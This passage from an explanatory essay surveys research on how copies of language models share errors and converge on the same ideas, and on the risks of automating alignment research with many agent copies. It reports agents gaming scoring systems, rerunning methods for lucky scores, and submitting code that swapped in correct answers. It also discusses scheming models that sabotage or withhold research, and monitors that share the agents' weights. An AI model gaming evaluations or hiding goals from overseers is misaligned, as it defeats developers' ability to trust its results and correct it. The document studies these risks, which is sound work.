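Questions without answer options avoid that problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.83, and it was still 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for how errors generally varied with the size of the true answer. The models therefore tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction. This adjustment is much weaker than Zinner's because it removes only the effect of the answer's size and leaves in everything else that makes a question hard.

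Faulty questions explain some shared failures, but apparently not most. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions, and some of the near-unanimous wrong answers came from flaws in the test. In the study of numerical estimates, the researchers flagged 5.5 percent of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

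A few of the hardest questions in the Colombian test were about a document that the models hadn't received, and another had "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer option. Even experts would struggle with these questions.

A vote fails both when the models share a misconception and when the question lacks necessary information. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a model with different training may correct a shared misconception but won't help when the information is missing.

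### Why models might share errors

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation, since all the major developers train on large parts of the public internet. If a false claim is common there, many models will learn it. Spiro offers some indirect evidence. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters tended to be too optimistic or pessimistic about the same subjects as the models, which suggests that the models learned these tendencies from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the match disappeared in later questions.

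An experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that what models learn before their final training contributes to their shared mistakes. Two models had the same base model and the same further training, except for the random seed, the number that determines the training's random choices. When they judged other models' answers, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the seed did little to make their errors differ, but because the two models also shared a training method, the experiment can't show how much of the similarity came from the base model.

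Similar post-training could also make models converge on the same answers. Developers commonly train models to give answers people prefer, which can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding considers this a possible reason for GPT-4.1's overconfidence but didn't test it. Althoubi's comparison shows that written reasoning concentrates errors, but it used the same weights with and without written reasoning, so it can't show which part of training is responsible.

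Models may also pick up each other's mistakes, along with skills, when developers train one model on text written by another. This might explain why models from unrelated companies sometimes give nearly identical wrong answers, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers could test it properly by training several models that differ only in whether their training data included another model's output, then comparing their errors.

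Finally, models can fail together because they receive the same misleading input. In one of Zinner's experiments, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Giving current models the same wrong evidence had no clear effect, but that test used only 100 questions.

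## How copies converge on the same ideas

Shared errors are easiest to count when every question has one right answer. But developers also want groups of agents to propose research projects, designs or explanations, which can have many acceptable answers. A group can fail at these tasks even if none of its answers are wrong, because its members all propose the same few ideas.

### Favorites and rare ideas

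A hundred researchers who each pick at random from 100 equally promising ideas will test about 63 different ones, as in the earlier example. Copies of a model don't pick so evenly. If the model proposes idea i with probability pᵢ, and n copies work without seeing each other's proposals, the expected number of different ideas is

the sum over all ideas of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the chance that at least one copy proposes the corresponding idea. Suppose ten ideas each make up 8 percent of the model's proposals, and the other 90 ideas share the remaining 20 percent.

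| Copies | Different ideas, all equally likely | Different ideas, ten favorites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 28 |
| 400 | 98 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 |

The ideas a model proposes most often hardly reduce the number of different ideas from ten copies, but they cut the number from 100 copies by more than half. A small trial will therefore make a model look more varied than it turns out to be in a large group. The model still produces rare ideas, but each one appears only once in 450 proposals.

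For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. To find duplicates, they converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates, and by the end the model was producing almost no new ones.

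The true number may have been higher, because this test becomes stricter as the pool grows. If 1 percent of pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8 by accident, a new idea would have an 87 percent chance of matching at least one of 200 earlier ones. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, but a threshold that rarely misjudges a single pair can still produce many errors over thousands of comparisons.

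Expert reviewers nevertheless rated the model's top ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with the duplication, because a reviewer who reads one proposal can't tell that the model has written it dozens of times with small changes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that no score for single ideas can detect this. The ratings were also a poor guide to results. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures.

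Si and colleagues collected only 49 human ideas, far too few to show how soon people would start repeating each other. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Moon and colleagues compared human and AI essays instead. Each additional AI essay added fewer new ideas to the collection than each additional human essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew.

### AI proposals and published papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison with human research. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of 12 scientific fields, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. Each idea started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. They used five models and five frameworks, programs that organize how a model develops an idea. The simplest framework sent a single prompt. AI Scientist had the model criticize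 and revise its own idea, and ResearchAgent had it develop the problem, method and experiment in separate stages. Agent Laboratory staged a dialogue between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist ran a tournament between hypotheses.

They measured breadth as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between ideas in the same research area. For comparison, they calculated the same figure for the human papers that had served as starting points. They also measured how far each idea lay from the average of its five starting papers, and compared this with the distance for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

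| | Breadth | Distance from starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |

The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than the human papers and stayed closer to the papers they started from. Agent Laboratory, one of the frameworks, was prompted for an idea unlike anything seen before, and its ideas moved almost as far from the starting papers as human research did. But they were also more similar to each other than those of any other framework, apparently because asking every copy to be original sent many of them in the same direction.

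Using different models helped only a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closed about a third of the gap to human papers. Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea with its starting papers. About 90 percent of the ideas had a method not found in those papers, but only 10.5 percent had a new research question.

The comparison of distances is somewhat unfair to the agents. A human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited even one of the five starting papers, perhaps only for a technique, so it could be about a different subject. The agents had to work from all five, and ResearchAgent's prompt required the model to keep one of them as its focal point.

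The breadth result is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights. The human authors had different instruments, data and training, while the agents had only five abstracts and whatever else they looked up, so the agents' proposals may be narrower partly because they had less information to draw on. Embeddings also reflect style, and 200,000 proposals by a few models are probably more alike in style than papers by thousands of authors.

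Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and none is among today's strongest. Yet the most capable one, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, so there is no sign that more capable models produce a wider range of ideas. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in every field except mathematics, although they stayed closer to their starting papers there too.

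### The artificial hivemind

Different models also give similar answers outside research. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same nine words.

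These similarity scores make the models look more uniform than they are. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to different requests. But two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 only two to three times as often.

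Schaeffer and colleagues still found obvious convergence when they counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned the habit from them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to a few prompts for comparison, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

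In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different developers' models. For the biology papers, it was 0.76 and 0.69.

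Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different ideas in a set by treating similar texts as partly the same. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. For biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

Ten different hypotheses would score only 3.2 if each pair had a similarity of 0.7, as different ideas typically did in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, so the scores don't show that the models had only about three ideas. Comparing the two scores is more informative. Replacing ten copies of one model with ten different models raised the score by about a fifth to a quarter, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes that a mixture of models will produce very different ideas.

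### Eighteen agents and one name

Exact matches avoid the problems of similarity scores, and Anthropic saw several in its experiments with groups of agents. In an early version of the fantasy-game project, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

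Each agent in another group was told to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Copies' tendency to act alike does little harm when two agents choose the same branch name or write the same story, but it does more when agents compete for something scarce. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity, they all requested access as often as they could, up to 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the whole group made the system nearly useless. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

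Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in the experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, though the experiments included no groups of people for comparison.

A small pilot supports the point about histories. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku used information about each of 24 researchers to propose one research direction per person. After the team merged near-duplicates, 22 distinct ideas remained. But the researchers came from three areas of AI, so even a very repetitive model would have been unlikely to give them all the same idea. The arithmetic of a model's favorite ideas also suggests that 24 proposals are too few to reveal much duplication.

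### What discussion adds

Copies can produce the same idea without communicating. Discussion could make their ideas more varied, if copies avoid what others have already proposed, or it could make their ideas more similar.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents discuss a topic in AI research and then write one joint proposal. For each of 20 topics and each group size, they held 50 separate discussions and calculated the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of the 50 proposals. The score divided by the number of agents in the group fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven.

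The steep drop in the figure per agent comes almost entirely from dividing by a larger number. The score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32. If it had not changed, the figure per agent would have dropped to 0.44. There is also no obvious reason for variety across discussions to grow in proportion to the number of agents in each one, since every group still writes a single proposal. Even so, more than doubling the size of the groups, at considerable expense, made their proposals only about 7 percent more varied.

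The transcripts suggest how discussion can narrow a group's ideas. In groups with a senior leader, members opened with phrases such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61 percent of discussions, and with open disagreement in fewer than 1 percent. In one discussion of reinforcement learning, the final proposal combined the two subjects the leader had assigned at the start. But the members were following instructions, and a human assistant might have done the same.

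Chen and colleagues blame the loss of variety mainly on how agents interact, and recommend letting them write down ideas independently before they talk. Their controlled comparison gives only weak support for this. When the agents were told to act as senior researchers, groups that wrote independently first produced less varied proposals than groups that talked from the start (2.67 versus 3.13). When the agents played first-year PhD students, writing first made no clear difference.

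There is clearer evidence that agents converge when they can see what everyone else has chosen. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a simulated group one of two meaningless options at random. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice, and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't tell it to follow the majority or to reach agreement. For nine of the ten models they tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

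P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that favor the first option minus the share that favor the other, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 60 percent of a group favors the first option, then m = 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60 percent of the time, so the lead does not tend to grow. With β = 3.75, a value that fits the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the next agent chooses it 82 percent of the time, and the lead keeps growing until all the agents agree.

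For most models, β was lower in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups stop reaching full agreement at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The evidence at that size is limited because their preprint includes only one full run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All these models are also now old.

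*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its simulations, agents recognized a large majority at any group size but had more trouble spotting a slim majority in a long list. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and think the social setting of the prompt matters. If perception is the cause, models that read long lists more accurately should be able to agree in larger groups.

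These agents lost nothing by following the majority, because neither option was better. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. But they also show that copies can converge without having the same favorite. The agents were split roughly evenly at first, and an accidental lead for one option was enough to make them unanimous. A shared forum that displays the most popular research directions might have a similar effect, unless the agents have good reasons to resist it.

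### People cluster too

Human scientists also crowd into popular subjects, and people asked for a slogan often reach for the same clichés, so the overlap among copies has to be compared with the overlap among people doing the same task. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people who had worked without AI on three tasks: writing short stories, inventing slogans for a smartphone, and thinking of unusual uses for common objects. On all three, the models' outputs were more alike than the people's. This remained true when the researchers compared story plots, slogan wording and the underlying uses of the objects instead of general similarity. The results varied with temperature and the personalities assigned to the models, so the extra overlap isn't a fixed property of the weights.

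Even a small amount of extra overlap can matter in a large group. Azad and Baten treat the extra overlap Δ as the chance that two outputs collide when two human ones would not. An output then has a chance of about 1 − e^(−XΔ) of colliding with at least one of X others. If Δ is 0.05, the chance is 39 percent with ten others and over 99 percent with a hundred. This model is simplified, because similarity between texts is a matter of degree.

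Large groups of agents have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove, such as the one about fluid flow. This is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading, because it shows that copies that converge on one idea can still be original if the idea is new to everyone else. The fluid-flow proof didn't depend on copies trying different approaches on their own, though, since OpenAI steered its groups toward them.

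Bisht and colleagues doubt that current agents can do natural science on their own, but they make an exception for mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof within seconds. In materials science, an attempt to make a new compound can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. Repeated ideas are a bigger problem when tests are this slow. In the example with ten favorites, a thousand copies produce 90 different ideas and 910 repeats. If testing an idea takes seconds, the repeats waste little time and the group gets to nearly all the rare ideas. A laboratory that can test only the first ten proposals will, on average, use eight of its tests on the favorites.

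## Many copies doing alignment research

Some problems in alignment research can be tested within hours, while nobody knows how to test others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they only ask whether some measured quantity improved. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the math is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, experiments and proofs can't settle the question, so people have to rely on thinking about it. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record in conceptual research is much weaker. He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual.

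The best results with groups of copies so far come from number-go-up problems.

### Nine copies and one score

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model only on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues used two small open-weight models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

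The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. If it is right 75 percent of the time after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

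Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum, a store of code and a server that scored their predictions. The copies reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look better than they were. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were adapting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. But that tuning can't explain most of the gain, because the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems after the researchers adjusted only its settings.

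### Assigned and unassigned directions

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine got no suggestions. Its members quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), although they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

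To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, or combining several models. They then calculated the entropy of the team's ideas at each point in time:

H = −(sum over all families of pᵢ log₂ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.2 bits. It is 1.0 bit if seven of them work on self-training and each of the other two has a family to itself, and zero if all nine work on the same family. In the team without assigned directions, entropy soon collapsed as agents crowded into a few families, including self-training. Assigning directions largely prevented this.

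The higher entropy at the start mainly shows that the agents followed instructions, since an agent told to reweight data will naturally propose ideas from that family. The later entropy is more informative, because the agents remained spread out even when they could read about each other's successes on the forum.

The effect on the score is less certain because Wen and colleagues ran only one full team of each kind. Agents on a team build on each other's findings, so one lucky discovery can help all nine. Only repeated runs would show how much of the difference came from the assigned directions.

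More detailed guidance seemed to hurt performance. In smaller development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one. They also did much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. That list again leaned heavily toward self-training, and many of its ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice.

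### Gains that did not carry over

The agents' best method scored 0.47 on judging computer code, about half its score on mathematics but twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved performance by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect their way of reading out the model's preferences was too crude, and they tested only one method, so the result doesn't show that the others would fail. But it fits their observation that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

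Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, or used the scoring system in ways its designers had not intended. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the results they caught.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open-weight model. The agents shared a survey of the research literature, a forum and a leaderboard. Each method could use one chip for about half an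 hour.

Every kind of misbehavior had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the average share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The averaging gave a method zero if even one benchmark did not improve. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. The top methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

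Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' best method in each run closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the average human idea. Anthropic reports that the best agent method there was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per problem.

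The agents converged here too. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. On power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer some answers over others. But this time convergence didn't seem to hold the agents back, since scores rose while variety stayed flat or declined slightly. Starting agents from human ideas made no difference, and neither did giving each of five agents a different human idea.

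Some of this evidence is weak because the reported score is that of the best method so far, which will rise whether or not variety matters. The trial with five different ideas is a better test. Its apparent conflict with the experiment on weak-to-strong supervision may come from how the agents were instructed. Agents in that experiment got vague suggestions, while agents in the five-idea trial each got one specific proposal and had to carry it out faithfully before changing it. Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas worked worse than vague directions.

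The problems also differed. Researchers have published many methods for reducing sycophancy, so a technique that every copy prefers may already be good, in which case the copies lose little by all working to improve it. On weak-to-strong supervision, earlier methods had mostly scored around 0.2, so an agent that stuck to familiar approaches had less to build on.

In two further runs, the agents could use only methods that a language model judged novel enough. These runs scored as well as or better than ordinary runs. But in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

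Anthropic also ran an experiment closer to the eventual purpose of automated alignment research, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 of its examples closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to choose its best data, so the model trained on that data may be further behind the released one in ordinary use.

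Opus 4.8 also checked records of the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 of about 1,600 cases. Most of these agents had rerun a method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal intentions to cheat in its written reasoning. However, the monitor ran the same model as the agents, so the count will leave out any practice that Opus 4.8 doesn't classify as cheating.

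Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because all ten problems already had benchmarks.

### A society of 936 agents

Research usually involves choosing a question and interpreting the answer, and a fixed score can't test either. The largest experiment on this kind of work is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. Humans set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so many had similar training.

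The agents were good at checking numbers. They recomputed headline results from saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected one of their own claims before they published the study.

They could also find serious errors by reading code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, and when its reviewers ran out of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code for three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes, it found that none of the code matched the claims in its paper. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

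Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so an objection was almost no evidence that a paper was still faulty. The reviewers couldn't tell an author who admitted a limitation from one who hid it. Because many ran on related models, they also shared blind spots.

Their criticisms were still useful as suggestions for what to test. One agent wrote programs to test 276 of them on the papers' data. The tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. So reviewers that can't judge a paper reliably may still find its weak points, if someone tests their criticisms.

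Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built such a test into a smaller system. A reviewer from a different model family reruns each study before the author revises it. All five studies led to finished papers. Other AI reviewers judged the papers at or near academic workshop standard, but they read only the text, so their verdict is weaker evidence than the rerun.

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, the agents were much worse at interpreting numbers than at checking them. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent presented this as proof that there was no effect. An alignment researcher with the same habit would conclude that a model is not deceptive because a test found no sign of deception.

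The agents also produced few new ideas. In continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, 20 percent of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90 percent of 166 human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor novelty, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection.

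A comparison with 202 human preprints found a much smaller difference, with human papers scoring only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But the judges were two language models that read only the text, and reviewers of this kind had performed poorly in the experiment itself. The true gap in novelty could therefore be considerably larger than 0.39 points suggests, but smaller than the gap between 20 and 90 percent.

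Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was also more rigorous than human work. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. How the agents worked therefore seems to have mattered more than their number.

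### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents using what they call a shadow evaluation, which poses questions that human researchers have just answered but not yet published. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of a paper, six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for running experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

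They did this for two papers. The agents handled all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

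The agents received plenty of criticism, but they responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. Over dozens of revisions, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems.

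The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, and newer models may do better. But the results suggest why a thousand copies might not have helped. If each copy gives up on a promising direction after the same kind of inadequate test, the group will give up on it too, and the thousand negative results will look like strong evidence.

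### One assumption in every project

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what such mistakes could mean for the safety of future models. They imagine that copies of one model do much of the research on whether its successor is safe. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the successor is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The developer uses this estimate to decide whether to deploy the successor.

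Researchers can't measure this probability directly, because nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real case. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because they lack clear criteria and people get them systematically wrong.

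Even if every study is sound, researchers can make mistakes when combining them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find evidence against scheming but rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

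Copies of one model make this mistake more likely because they tend to accept the same theories. A single instruction can also steer every project in the same direction. While developing his system, Fujimura found that the questions the agents chose shifted considerably when the one or two sentences describing the research area changed. If those sentences contain a questionable assumption, every copy that receives them may build on it.

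Internal review may not catch the mistake. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes how a team in a protein-design competition used separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review the work. The reviewer helped, but it couldn't guarantee correct results because the agents shared assumptions. Even eight AI reviewers from different model families together missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised in machine learning papers, according to *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026).

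Human review has limits too. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that people tend to overlook. Agents can also make mistakes that human researchers would be unlikely to make and that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested. If agents write papers faster than people can read them, reviewers will also be under pressure to hurry.

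Human scientists also share false assumptions. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. That delay did little harm, but in alignment research, a developer who believes a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

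Bowkis and colleagues argue that research could go wrong in this way, but they don't measure how much more often copies share such assumptions than human researchers do. Their case is also stronger when a safety assessment has to combine more evidence, since one decisive experiment would avoid most of the problem. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that humans can check thoroughly, which would at least reduce the number of hidden connections between results.

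### A flaw in the model's values

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. If they are, shared weights become more dangerous. A human institute with one saboteur among a hundred researchers has 99 others who might notice. If a hidden goal is part of a model's weights, every copy may have it, including the copies that review research and watch for cheating. Their contexts differ, so they might not all act on the goal, but a developer couldn't count on any of them to report it.

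Carlsmith points out that scheming models could withhold good research as well as sabotage it. Human experts might recognize a bad paper, but they can't tell when a model has withheld a good one. Adding copies wouldn't help if all of them held back for the same reason.

Carlsmith still thinks that developers have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He recommends starting with work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and using large amounts of it to improve methods for evaluating the rest. For example, agents could study how well a model's behavior on easily checked tasks predicts its behavior on other tasks. He also expects help from outside the field, because companies that want to automate other kinds of work will face similar evaluation problems. But he warns that their solutions could come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may do less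 harm.

The order he proposes makes sense for copies, though the boundary between the two kinds of work isn't sharp. Even a routine experiment involves decisions about what to test and how to interpret the results, and all the copies may make these decisions the same way.

### Where shared weights help

Shared weights also make some kinds of oversight easier. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI itself. When all the researchers are copies of one model, the developer has only one AI to evaluate. If a model passes 10,000 varied tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.03 percent of similar situations, and this applies to every copy. If the same tests were divided among 1,000 human researchers, each would take only ten, and someone who passed all ten might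 still fail in as many as a quarter of similar situations.

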